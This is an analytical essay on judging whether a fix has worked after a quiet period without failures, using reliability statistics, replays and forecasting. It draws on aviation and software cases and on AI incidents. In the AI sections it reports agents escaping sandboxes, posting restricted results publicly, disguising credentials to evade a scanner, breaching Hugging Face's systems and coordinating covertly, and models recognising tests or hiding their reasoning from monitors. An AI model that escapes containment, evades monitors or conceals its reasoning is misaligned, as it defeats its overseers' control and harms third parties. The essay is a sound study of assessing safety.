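Some records exclude less serious failures on purpose. OpenAI's July statement, for example, covers only *serious* circumventions of its safeguards. A severity threshold raises the upper bound on the overall failure rate, as a low detection probability does, because failures below the threshold aren't counted. If one failure in 50 is serious, 1,000 sessions without a serious failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of serious failures but 15% on the rate of all failures.

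Minor failures are often better evidence about the fix than the absence of serious ones. Suppose the same 1,000 sessions included 40 minor failures. If each had a 1 in 50 chance of turning out serious, there was a 45% chance that all 40 would stay minor. The absence of a serious failure is then weak evidence that the fix worked, and the 40 minor failures show that something is still wrong.

Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 contains many such lesser cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes some of them, including models that submitted real government forms and one that ran commands on a university's server through a flaw it had found. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September. A reader told only that there had been no further *serious* incidents would not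 have known about them. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected both of the October monitoring cases on the day they happened, but neither reached the company's top severity class, so a count limited to that class would omit both.

People also disagree about severity. When Services Australia confirmed the flaw that the OpenAI agent had exploited, it rated the incident's impact as "low". Nine days later the prime minister announced the breach, and in October an OpenAI executive apologised for it at a parliamentary inquiry. An operator that sets its severity threshold after seeing the incidents can nearly always find one that excludes them all. It should set the threshold before the quiet period starts and publish the number of incidents in every severity class.

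The O-rings on the space shuttle's boosters are a well-known example of minor failures that people took as reassurance. Hot gas had damaged the rings on seven of the 24 launches before Challenger, but no joint had failed completely. Counting only complete failures would have given an upper bound of 12% on the failure rate per launch, while counting damage would have given a rate of 29%. Seven damaged flights without a disaster were still consistent with a chance of up to 35% that a joint would fail completely on the next flight with damage.

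NASA counted even these damaged flights among the past successes it used to justify the risk. On one of them, according to Feynman's appendix, the gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was designed to carry without damage. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even though it has not collapsed. The rings' designers had not expected any erosion. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong", he wrote. Nobody understood why it was deeper on some flights than on others, so nobody could be sure that it would stop at a third next time.

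In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people judge such cases. They gave participants, including NASA staff, an account of a manager who had cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants still rated the manager whose spacecraft survived by luck about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and well above the one whose mission failed.

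In another of their experiments, participants controlling a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when severe weather was forecast. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to take the risk. This can be reasonable, because if the danger from storms is uncertain, each safe passage is some evidence that it is low. The spacecraft case is harder to defend, because participants who read about the lucky escape had learned that the design flaw was real, which should have lowered their opinion of the manager's decisions.

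If a second safeguard blocks an attempt after a fix, the attempt is a near miss. It shows that the second safeguard worked but that the fix did not prevent the attempt, and the record should include both facts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that blocking also makes it harder to learn what the model would have done next.

### When the log leaves out the kind of failure

A record can include every failure but omit what kind each one was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate how much worse a safety assessment is when this information is missing. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement, but a coarse log records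 only that it failed.

The analysis uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which assessors state only the beliefs they are willing to defend and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. In the example, the assessor is initially 90% sure that the monitor fails less than about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below a chosen limit. As long as no failures have been recorded, the coarse log is as good as a detailed one, because there are no failures to label.

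Suppose a single failure occurs after about 900 billion clean decisions. With the coarse log, the assessor would need roughly 10 billion more clean decisions to return to 95% confidence. With a detailed log, and evidence that even a good monitor occasionally fails in each of the two ways, the assessor would need about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. Without that evidence, no clean record would be long enough, because in the least favourable case a good monitor almost never fails in this particular way, and one such failure is then overwhelming evidence that the monitor is not good.

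An assessor with a coarse log may therefore believe that the calculation is cautious when it is far too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating it for every combination of failure types that the log allows and using the lowest resulting confidence. They chose the targets for illustration, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the gap. By the same reasoning, a log entry that records only "one incident since the repair" is a poor substitute for one that identifies what went wrong.

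The model assumes that the log includes every failure and that the labels in a detailed log are correct. If the log shows no failures, missing labels don't affect the result, but the result could still be wrong because a failure went unrecorded.

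## Recreating the conditions of the failure instead of waiting

A quiet period is weak evidence largely because it relies on the dangerous situation arising by itself. Often a tester can produce that situation on purpose. If a garage with a cold chamber can freeze the engine overnight, the owner of the car with the new sensor doesn't have to wait from April until the first frost to test it. The unfixed car fails on half of freezing mornings, so if the new sensor is useless, the chance of five clean starts in a row after nights in the chamber is about 3%.

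### Fourteen clean replays

A *replay* puts a repaired system in a situation where the old one failed. Suppose the old system failed in 20% of replays of a particular incident. If the fix did nothing, the chance of $n$ clean replays in a row is $0.8^n$, which is 4.4% for 14 replays and 0.9% for 21. McKenney uses the same calculation for crashing programs. If the situation comes up in one ordinary session out of 500, an operator who waited instead would need about 7,000 sessions to see it 14 times.

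Testers can also measure the old failure rate instead of guessing it, by running the old system through the same replays. The original incidents tend to overstate this rate, since people choose them for replay because the system failed in them. Failures will therefore tend to be less frequent in the replays even if the fix does nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a system failed once in each of ten scenarios, and its chance of failing in any of them is 20%. If testers run each scenario once more with a useless fix, they will see about two failures instead of ten, and the fix will seem to have removed 80% of the problem.

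The comparison needs a fair number of runs. If the old system fails in four of 20 runs and the new one in none of 20, luck alone would put all four failures in the old system's runs about 5% of the time. With ten failures in 50 runs against none in 50, that chance drops to about 1 in 1,700.

### How OpenAI redeployed its long-running model

OpenAI used replays before it restored staff access to a long-running model. On 20 July 2026, the company reported that the model had gone weeks without a recurrence. About two months earlier, it had announced that the same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry.

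During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, a user told it to share its results only in the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment it ran in, and then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task.

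OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, partly by making it better at remembering instructions during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.
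- It made it easier for users to inspect and control what the model was doing.

To test the monitor, OpenAI then replayed "a small set" of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the model's misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. "Considerably more" could describe a rise from 10% to 50% or from 60% to 95%.

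OpenAI gives three examples of the misses. The model started a second session in a less restricted mode that it did not need. It explored other machines belonging to its user without a good reason, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. It also issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the machine was already hanging and the command timed out. The low rating for this last case is debatable, because luck prevented the harm rather than a safeguard.

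The replays also show that the model still attempted such actions. OpenAI does not make clear whether it replayed the environments with the retrained model or the earlier one. If it used the retrained one, the training at best made the attempts rarer, and safety still depended heavily on the monitor.

A footnote adds that a replay will not always lead to the same misaligned action, because the model's behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction of the environment is imperfect. If a replay contains no missed violation, the monitor may have worked, or the model may never have tried anything dangerous. Only the dangerous attempts test the monitor, and OpenAI doesn't say how many there were.

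After these tests, OpenAI restored limited internal access, and by 20 July, several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

### What the clean weeks are worth

To turn those weeks into evidence, an outsider would need five figures that OpenAI did not publish:

- the number of sessions since the redeployment
- the number of hours the model worked in them
- how often triggering situations arose, such as a restriction standing between the model and its goal
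- the chance that the monitor or a user would have caught a serious circumvention
- how often serious circumventions happened before the pause

Here are two invented sets of figures, both consistent with everything in OpenAI's post. They assume that the old failure rate is known exactly.

| | Heavy use | Light use |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions since redeployment | 2,000 | 300 |
| Sessions with a triggering situation | 100 | 3 |
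| Chance that the unfixed system fails in such a session | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that somebody notices | 90% | 50% |
| Expected recurrences on record if the fix did nothing | 18 | 0.15 |
| Chance of a clean record anyway | 1 in 400 million | 86% |
| Upper bound on the failure rate in a triggering situation | 3.3% | none |

With heavy use, luck cannot explain the clean weeks. With light use, the clean weeks raise the chance that the fix works from 50% to only 54%. At this failure rate, a useless fix would still have a 5% chance of a clean record after about 5,900 sessions, almost 20 times as many. Twenty-nine clean replays would rule out luck equally well if the old system failed in 10% of them and testers noticed every failure.

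OpenAI's description only weakly indicates which column is closer. Access was limited, which suggests few sessions. But a single session can last for days, and staff had seen several failures during the first period of limited use, so triggering situations were probably not very rare.

OpenAI tuned the safeguards during these weeks. It writes that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it wanted to interrupt users less often without weakening the protection. It may have succeeded, but a monitor that interrupts less often can easily start to miss real violations, and part of the clean record comes from the stricter early version. OpenAI could run the same replays after each adjustment to check whether the protection has weakened.

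### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published its post, its security staff were tracing a far more serious failure. *Agents*, AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, had broken out of a test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model it calls IM1. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

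OpenAI's accompanying technical report describes a third model, from the same family as the company's forthcoming Astra. On 19 July, agents running on this model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says Astra itself was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

The agents that entered Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safety classifiers it uses in its products. The runs also lacked those products' system prompts and automatic reviews. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these evaluations.

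OpenAI does not say whether IM1 is the model it had redeployed. The two sound alike, since both were internal, unusually persistent and used by few people. The dates are weak evidence that they were different models, because OpenAI announced the geometry result in the second half of May, while IM1 came out of training runs that started during May and June. If they were the same model, the redeployment ended within days of the post, since OpenAI had stopped all use of IM1 by 25 July.

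The claim of 20 July is tenable only if it covers just staff sessions with the redeployed model under its new safeguards, and on that reading the intrusion falls outside it. On 5 July, probably after the redeployment had begun, OpenAI's security staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server that supplied software packages to the test environments. That was a serious circumvention, and OpenAI had observed it. Anyone who took the post to mean that the company's models had stopped breaking out of their sandboxes would have been badly wrong.

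The incident is weak evidence against the new safeguards, because nobody had switched them on in these tests. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The incident is much stronger evidence about which situations trigger the behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised to help each other. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason. Anyone judging the redeployment would therefore want to know how often staff gave the model a task it could not complete and let it keep trying.

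### Passing the old incident and failing a new one

OpenAI had tried to repair the package server before the intrusion. On 5 and 6 July, it blocked the weakness that the agents had used and revoked their credentials. It also rebuilt the server, which erased the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI reports that on 8 July, agents used a different weakness in the same server to reach the internet and found a new way to leave each other messages. If OpenAI had replayed the earlier attack after the repair, on 7 July, the attack would probably have failed every time, because the weakness it depended on was gone.

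The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company had already used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. It is good news that the monitoring catches the July incident, but this is weaker evidence that it would catch an incident nobody has studied. A developer with enough past incidents can withhold some from the people making the repair and use only those for the final replays.

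Even small changes in wording can matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, then estimated how often safety-trained models would give a harmful answer to each version. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries with the original wording and 19% of the time with the worst rewording. A thousand replays of the original would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

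Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent trials of the fix. Suppose testers replay five incidents 20 times each and see no failure. With 100 independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3%. But if the fix handles a given scenario either every time or never, the repeats add no information and there are only five trials. The upper bound on the share of scenarios that the fix does not handle is then 45%, and this assumes that the five are typical of future ones.

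Running each scenario only once is not enough either. When Angell and colleagues sampled one answer from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

### Replays that a model recognises

A car engine responds to cold in a test chamber as it would on a cold morning, but an AI model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. In March 2026, OpenAI published measurements of this test recognition from the training of o3, one of its reasoning models. During a stage meant to make the model more capable, the share of alignment tests that it identified as such in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. Earlier work had found that this recognition affected how often o3 misbehaved.

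If a model recognised a fifth of its tests as tests and behaved perfectly in those, testers would need only slightly more clean replays to reach the 5% level in the earlier example, 18 instead of 14. A fix that makes recognition more common is a more serious problem. If training on past incidents teaches a model to recognise replays of those incidents but doesn't change its behaviour in ordinary use, every replay will be clean even though the fix is useless. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the clean replays are no evidence that the fix works.

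OpenAI describes one way this could happen. Developers turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests, then improve the model until it passes them. This may favour models that misbehave only when they expect nobody to notice. The first of OpenAI's four changes before the redeployment was to build tests from observed failures. That change carries this risk, though there is no evidence that it had this effect.

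Reading the model's reasoning cannot rule the problem out. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, o3's rate of misaligned actions dropped from 95.2% late in that stage of training to 0.7% in the released version, and its rate of written reasoning about grading or oversight dropped from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

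One remedy is to make replays more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, keep the beginning of each, and have a new model write the next reply. They then count how often the model misbehaves. The new models took these simulations for tests about as rarely as they took real conversations for tests.

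Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked their forecasts against what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

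Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Their largest errors came mainly from a mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one, the imperfection OpenAI mentions in its footnote. If replays understated a 20% failure rate by a factor of 21, the unfixed system would fail in only about 1% of them and would pass 14 in a row 87% of the time. Running the unfixed system through the same replays would reveal the problem.

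### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

Even a perfectly realistic sample will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million replies. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred. They estimate the probability that each prompt would produce a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. To do this, they can sample many answers to the same prompt or, with less computation, calculate the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful answer.

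The highest of these probabilities matter most, because a few unusually dangerous prompts often account for much of the risk. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and look at the ten prompts with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, suggests that in this upper tail the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten scores and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line implies

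$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor.

Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by the same factor, the exponent is 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000, a failure probability of about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, or about 1 in 60. A test that used each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no failures, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

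Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit specific information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

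The method would help a developer judge a fix without waiting for a failure, by comparing the estimated probabilities before and after the repair. These estimates distinguish a worst prompt that fails once in ten thousand tries from one that fails once in a billion, whereas 1,000 clean trials give an upper bound of 0.3% in both cases. But Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts, and their experiments never went beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Their tests of misaligned actions also used multiple-choice questions, which differ greatly from the work of an agent running on its own for days.

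Estimating very small probabilities takes many samples, but Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer. They alter a model's internal activity to create a deliberately unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and correct for how much less likely the original model is to give each one. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate a rate that low with about 500 samples. Using the estimates for 30% of their reworded requests, they could also predict the worst cases among the rest quite accurately. The method needs access to a model's internal workings, and they tried it only on fairly small models giving single answers without extended reasoning.

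### Learning from deployment

To use replays and forecasts, somebody has to know what kind of failure to look for. This limitation is the best argument for what OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, which means giving a model to a few users, watching it closely, pausing when something goes wrong, and widening access once the problem is under control. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Limited use of its long-running model, for example, revealed failures that the earlier tests had missed. OpenAI adds that when the model improved on tests built from those failures, it also behaved more safely in later use.

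Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" about its 2019 release of GPT-2 in an earlier statement of its approach. He also argued that the statement favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If a developer sets the burden of proof there, almost any quiet period is enough to justify wider access, and a quiet period will often follow even a useless fix.

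Learning from deployment also depends on noticing failures and acting on them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised there was no need to stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

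Limited access also doesn't always keep the consequences inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted on GitHub, but other people had already copied the method. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite the model's post. No harm came of this, but if the model had posted something more dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

OpenAI can fairly argue that more testing before deployment would not necessarily have been safer, because the Hugging Face intrusion happened in a test. Deliberately creating dangerous situations produces evidence faster, but it also produces failures faster if the fix does not work. A replay of a serious incident therefore needs containment that does not depend on the fix.

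Forlini reports that OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts require staff to pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

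## When a record supports confidence that the cause is gone

Replays and quiet periods are evidence about how often a system fails. An engineer who finds and replaces a cracked wire has a different kind of evidence, a reason to expect that the system can no longer fail that way. Confidence that a fix removed the cause nearly always depends on both kinds.

### From 70% to 98%, or only to 86%

Let $q$ be the probability, before the quiet period begins, that the fix removed the cause. Suppose for now that a fix which did not remove the cause left the old failure rate $\lambda$ exactly as it was. A useless fix then has a chance of $e^{-\lambda T}$ of getting through a quiet period of length $T$, and Bayes' rule gives

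$$P(\text{cause removed, given no recurrence})=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)e^{-\lambda T}}$$

Let $q$ be the probability, before the period begins, that the fix removed the cause. If the old rate would have produced three failures on average over the period, a useless fix would still be followed by no failures 5% of the time. With $q$ at 70%, a period without failures raises the probability that the cause is gone to 98%. With $q$ at 10%, it raises it to 69%.

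That calculation leaves out fixes that work partly. Suppose half of the remaining 30% belongs to a partial fix that cut the failure rate tenfold, and the other half to a useless one:

| What the fix did | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the cause | 70% | 100% | 85.5% |
| Cut the failure rate tenfold | 15% | 74% | 13.6% |
| Nothing | 15% | 5% | 0.9% |

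The quiet period nearly rules out the possibility that the fix did nothing, but it is hardly any evidence against the possibility that the fix only partly worked. To reach 98% again, the quiet period would have to be almost eight times as long.

This matters more over longer periods. Another period of the same length has a 96% chance of passing without a recurrence, because even the partial fix would probably prevent one for that long. For a period ten times as long, the chance is only 86%, because the partial fix would almost certainly fail at some point.

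### Where the 70% comes from

The 70% has to come from something other than the quiet period, or the same evidence would count twice. It helps to ask separately whether the engineers have found the real cause and whether their change removes it. If they are 80% sure of the cause and 90% sure that the change would remove it, $q$ is 72%.

Being able to switch a failure on and off is very good evidence about its cause. UNSW's *If You Didn't Fix It, It Ain't Fixed*, a course page for programmers, advises students to apply a fix to a clean copy of the code, check that it reliably stops a failure they could reliably reproduce, then remove the fix and check that the failure returns. If it doesn't return, something else stopped it, perhaps the logging code that McKenney warns about. Removing the fix is usually too dangerous outside a test environment.

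Review by colleagues can catch a wrong diagnosis as well as a faulty repair. A mathematical proof can show only that a piece of code never makes a certain error on any input, provided that the specification is right and the rest of the system behaves as the proof assumes. It is little help if a different component caused the failure. In the example, a perfect proof would raise the 90% to 100%, but $q$ only from 72% to 80%.

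### How often fixes fail

Another way to estimate $q$ is to use the track record of similar fixes. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined samples of fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, the figure was 39%.

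Yin and colleagues attribute incorrect fixes to a lack of knowledge about the code, and report that 27% of them came from developers who had never touched the files involved. That figure means little without the corresponding share for correct fixes. If these developers also wrote 27% of the correct fixes, their inexperience with the files made no difference.

A year earlier, in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues looked for bad fixes among bugs that programmers had closed and later reopened. They read the comments on reopened bugs in three open-source projects and found that a bad fix was responsible in 66% to 80% of cases. In the Apache foundation's database of 31,201 bugs, they counted 1,977 bad fixes, or 6% of the total, and 830 duplicate reports of them, which bring the share to 9%. The true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out bad fixes to bugs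 that nobody reopened.

Gu and colleagues judge a fix by its *coverage*, the share of bug-triggering inputs it handles correctly, and its *disruption*, the new errors it introduces. One bug in Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript, took three fixes in three months. The first missed a case that the programmer had written in the code he had "no idea what to do" about. The second covered every case but broke something else, and the third worked. Gu and colleagues say that programmers usually test a fix by rerunning the input that caused the failure, and a fix with poor coverage can easily pass that test.

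Security flaws are a harsher test, because attackers look for the cases that a patch missed. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a patch ready. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, counted 18 zero-days that attackers had used and that came to light in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four were variants of zero-days that attackers had exploited in 2021. In a post about a flaw in Apple's Safari browser, Stone puts the share of variants in 2020 at 25%. Developers fixed the Safari flaw in 2013 but reintroduced it in 2016, and it emerged in 2022 that attackers were using it.

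These figures are shares of attacks, not of patches. If vendors patched 1,000 flaws and nine came back in another form, fewer than 1% of the patches failed, even if those nine made up half of all attacks. The figures are still a reason to give a quiet period less weight when somebody is searching for a way around the fix. An attacker who finds a situation where the fix fails will create it deliberately, even if it would almost never arise by chance. The same may be true of an AI agent that keeps trying to get past a restriction.

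A complete repair may also require several patches. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) study security flaws in open-source software that took more than one patch, and write that such patches are still difficult to analyse and apply. An operator who installs only one of them may have a partial fix without knowing it.

For a routine software repair, these studies suggest starting with $q$ at about 75% to 85%, or nearer 60% if the fault depends on timing. Both figures are rough, because some of the incorrect fixes removed the original bug but introduced another, and the researchers probably missed other bad fixes. There is no comparable count for AI systems. More failures followed both Waymo's first school-bus update and OpenAI's first repair of its package server, but these cases are well known partly for that reason, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate.

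### A battery fix with no known cause

Engineers can sometimes make a system safer without knowing why it failed. In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries on two Boeing 787s overheated within nine days of each other, one on a parked aircraft in Boston and the other in flight over Japan. Boeing had expected a battery cell to vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown only about 52,000 hours in service. Regulators grounded the fleet.

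Investigators had not confirmed a root cause when the 787 returned to service that April. Boeing had changed the battery and charger to make overheating less likely, and had added insulation to stop overheating from spreading between cells. It had also enclosed the battery in a steel box with a pipe to carry smoke out of the aircraft.

On 14 January 2014, maintenance staff at Tokyo's Narita airport saw white smoke outside a parked 787. One of the eight cells in its main battery had vented. There was no fire, and no passengers were on board.

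Whether the fix worked depends on which failure one counts. It was supposed to prevent cells from overheating and to contain the harm if one did. A cell overheated within nine months, but the fix contained the harm, so a record that counted only fires would not have shown the recurrence.

The evidence that the changes prevented battery failures was weak. If the fleet averaged 80 aircraft flying eight hours a day between the return to service and the Narita event, it flew about 165,000 hours. At the old rate, about six batteries would have failed in that time. One did, but the old rate is based on only two events. Even if the changes had made no difference, there would have been a 14% chance that at least two of the three failures fell in the first 52,000 hours.

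A containment box that worked only half the time would have had an even chance of passing its one test in service, so confidence in it had to come mainly from its design and from tests on the ground. A big advantage of containment is that engineers can test it by making a cell overheat on purpose, without knowing why cells overheat in flight. US investigators concluded in late 2014 that a short circuit inside one cell had started the Boston fire, but they never established for certain what caused it to short-circuit.

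When OpenAI redeployed its long-running model, it used both retraining for prevention and the session monitor for containment. Each needs its own estimate of $q$.

### Assuming the worst about an incomplete fix

The tenfold cut in the first example was an arbitrary choice. A partial fix might just as well have cut the rate by half or by a factor of a million, and few assessors could defend a precise probability for each. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the need to choose. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo worked out a simple case in 2013, which goes as follows:

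1. The assessor asserts one number, the probability $q$ that the system is free of faults, and makes no claim about how often it would fail otherwise.
2. The remaining $1-q$ could belong to any failure rate above zero, or to any mixture of such rates.
3. For each possibility, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next $m$ trials will be clean, given that the last $n$ were.
4. The assessor reports the lowest of these chances.

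In the worst case, all of the remaining probability sits on a single failure rate $y$. A high rate is not the worst, because the clean record has already made it implausible. A very low rate isn't either, because it would probably cause no trouble in the next $m$ trials. The worst rate is low enough to have produced the clean record by luck and high enough to cause a failure soon. The chance that the next $m$ trials are clean is then

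$$\frac{q+(1-q)(1-y)^{n+m}}{q+(1-q)(1-y)^{n}}$$

and the assessor finds the $y$ that makes this smallest. With $q$ at 70% and 1,000 clean trials, the worst rate for the next 1,000 is about one failure in 1,270 trials. The chance that they will all be clean is therefore at least 91%, whatever the truth about incomplete fixes. Here are the minimum chances for other cases:

| Probability of no fault ($q$) | Next stretch a tenth as long as the record | Equally long | Ten times as long |
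|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| 70% | 99% | 91% | 77% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97% | 93% |

The uniform prior, which rules out a complete fix, gave 50% for an equally long stretch and 9% for one ten times as long. Even a modest, defensible $q$ makes a large difference.

But under the same method, the conservative probability that the fault is gone stays at 70% no matter how long the quiet period lasts. In the worst case, the other 30% is the probability that a fault remains but causes failures so rarely that the record is no evidence against it. The earlier increases to 98% and 86% came from assuming that an incomplete fix would leave the failure rate at a particular, noticeable level. Anyone who claims that a quiet period has raised confidence in *removal* is relying on some such assumption and should state it.

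### Why airliner software gets approved

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that aviation already relies on something like $q$. Aviation requires that no catastrophic failure be expected in the life of all aircraft of one type, which may mean 100 million to a billion flights. Test flights before approval provide perhaps 1,000. Most of the other evidence comes from people checking requirements and code, who don't expect to find faults at that stage. Rushby and colleagues think the purpose of this work is to justify a high probability that there is no serious fault.

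If a faulty system fails with probability $p$ on each flight, the chance of $n$ independent flights without a failure is

$$q+(1-q)(1-p)^n$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as the flights accumulate, but the first does not depend on $n$. An assessor who can justify a $q$ of 99% can therefore be at least 99% confident that the problem will not recur during the entire life of the fleet.

Justifying the 99% is the hard part. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that met a given set of standards and estimate how many would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those standards address. They also proposed counting how many such systems in service had never failed in this way. They accept that both approaches have weaknesses. One problem with counting is that a system with a very rare fault can look the same as a system without one.

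Certifiers can, however, approve six months of flying by a small fleet before they have confidence in the whole lifetime, then use that record to support the next six months with more aircraft. At a $q$ of 90%, each new period has at least a 97% chance of being clean, as long as it contains no more flights than the record so far.

### After a recurrence

A single failure shows that the system was not free of faults. If the assessor asserted only $q$, the failure rate could then be anything up to 100%, so the minimum chance of a future without failures drops to zero, even if the system worked a million times before the failure and a million times after it.

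Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, expect readers to find this result too pessimistic, but attribute it to how little the assessor was willing to assert. The assessor can assert more before the record begins, for example a probability that the failure rate lies between one in a million and one in 100,000 trials. The lower end of the range must be above zero. Otherwise, the worst case would put that probability on a fault too rare to have caused the failure, and the minimum chance of future clean trials would still be zero. With such a range, clean trials after the failure can restore confidence up to a limit, which in this example is a minimum chance of about 90% that the next 10,000 trials will be clean.

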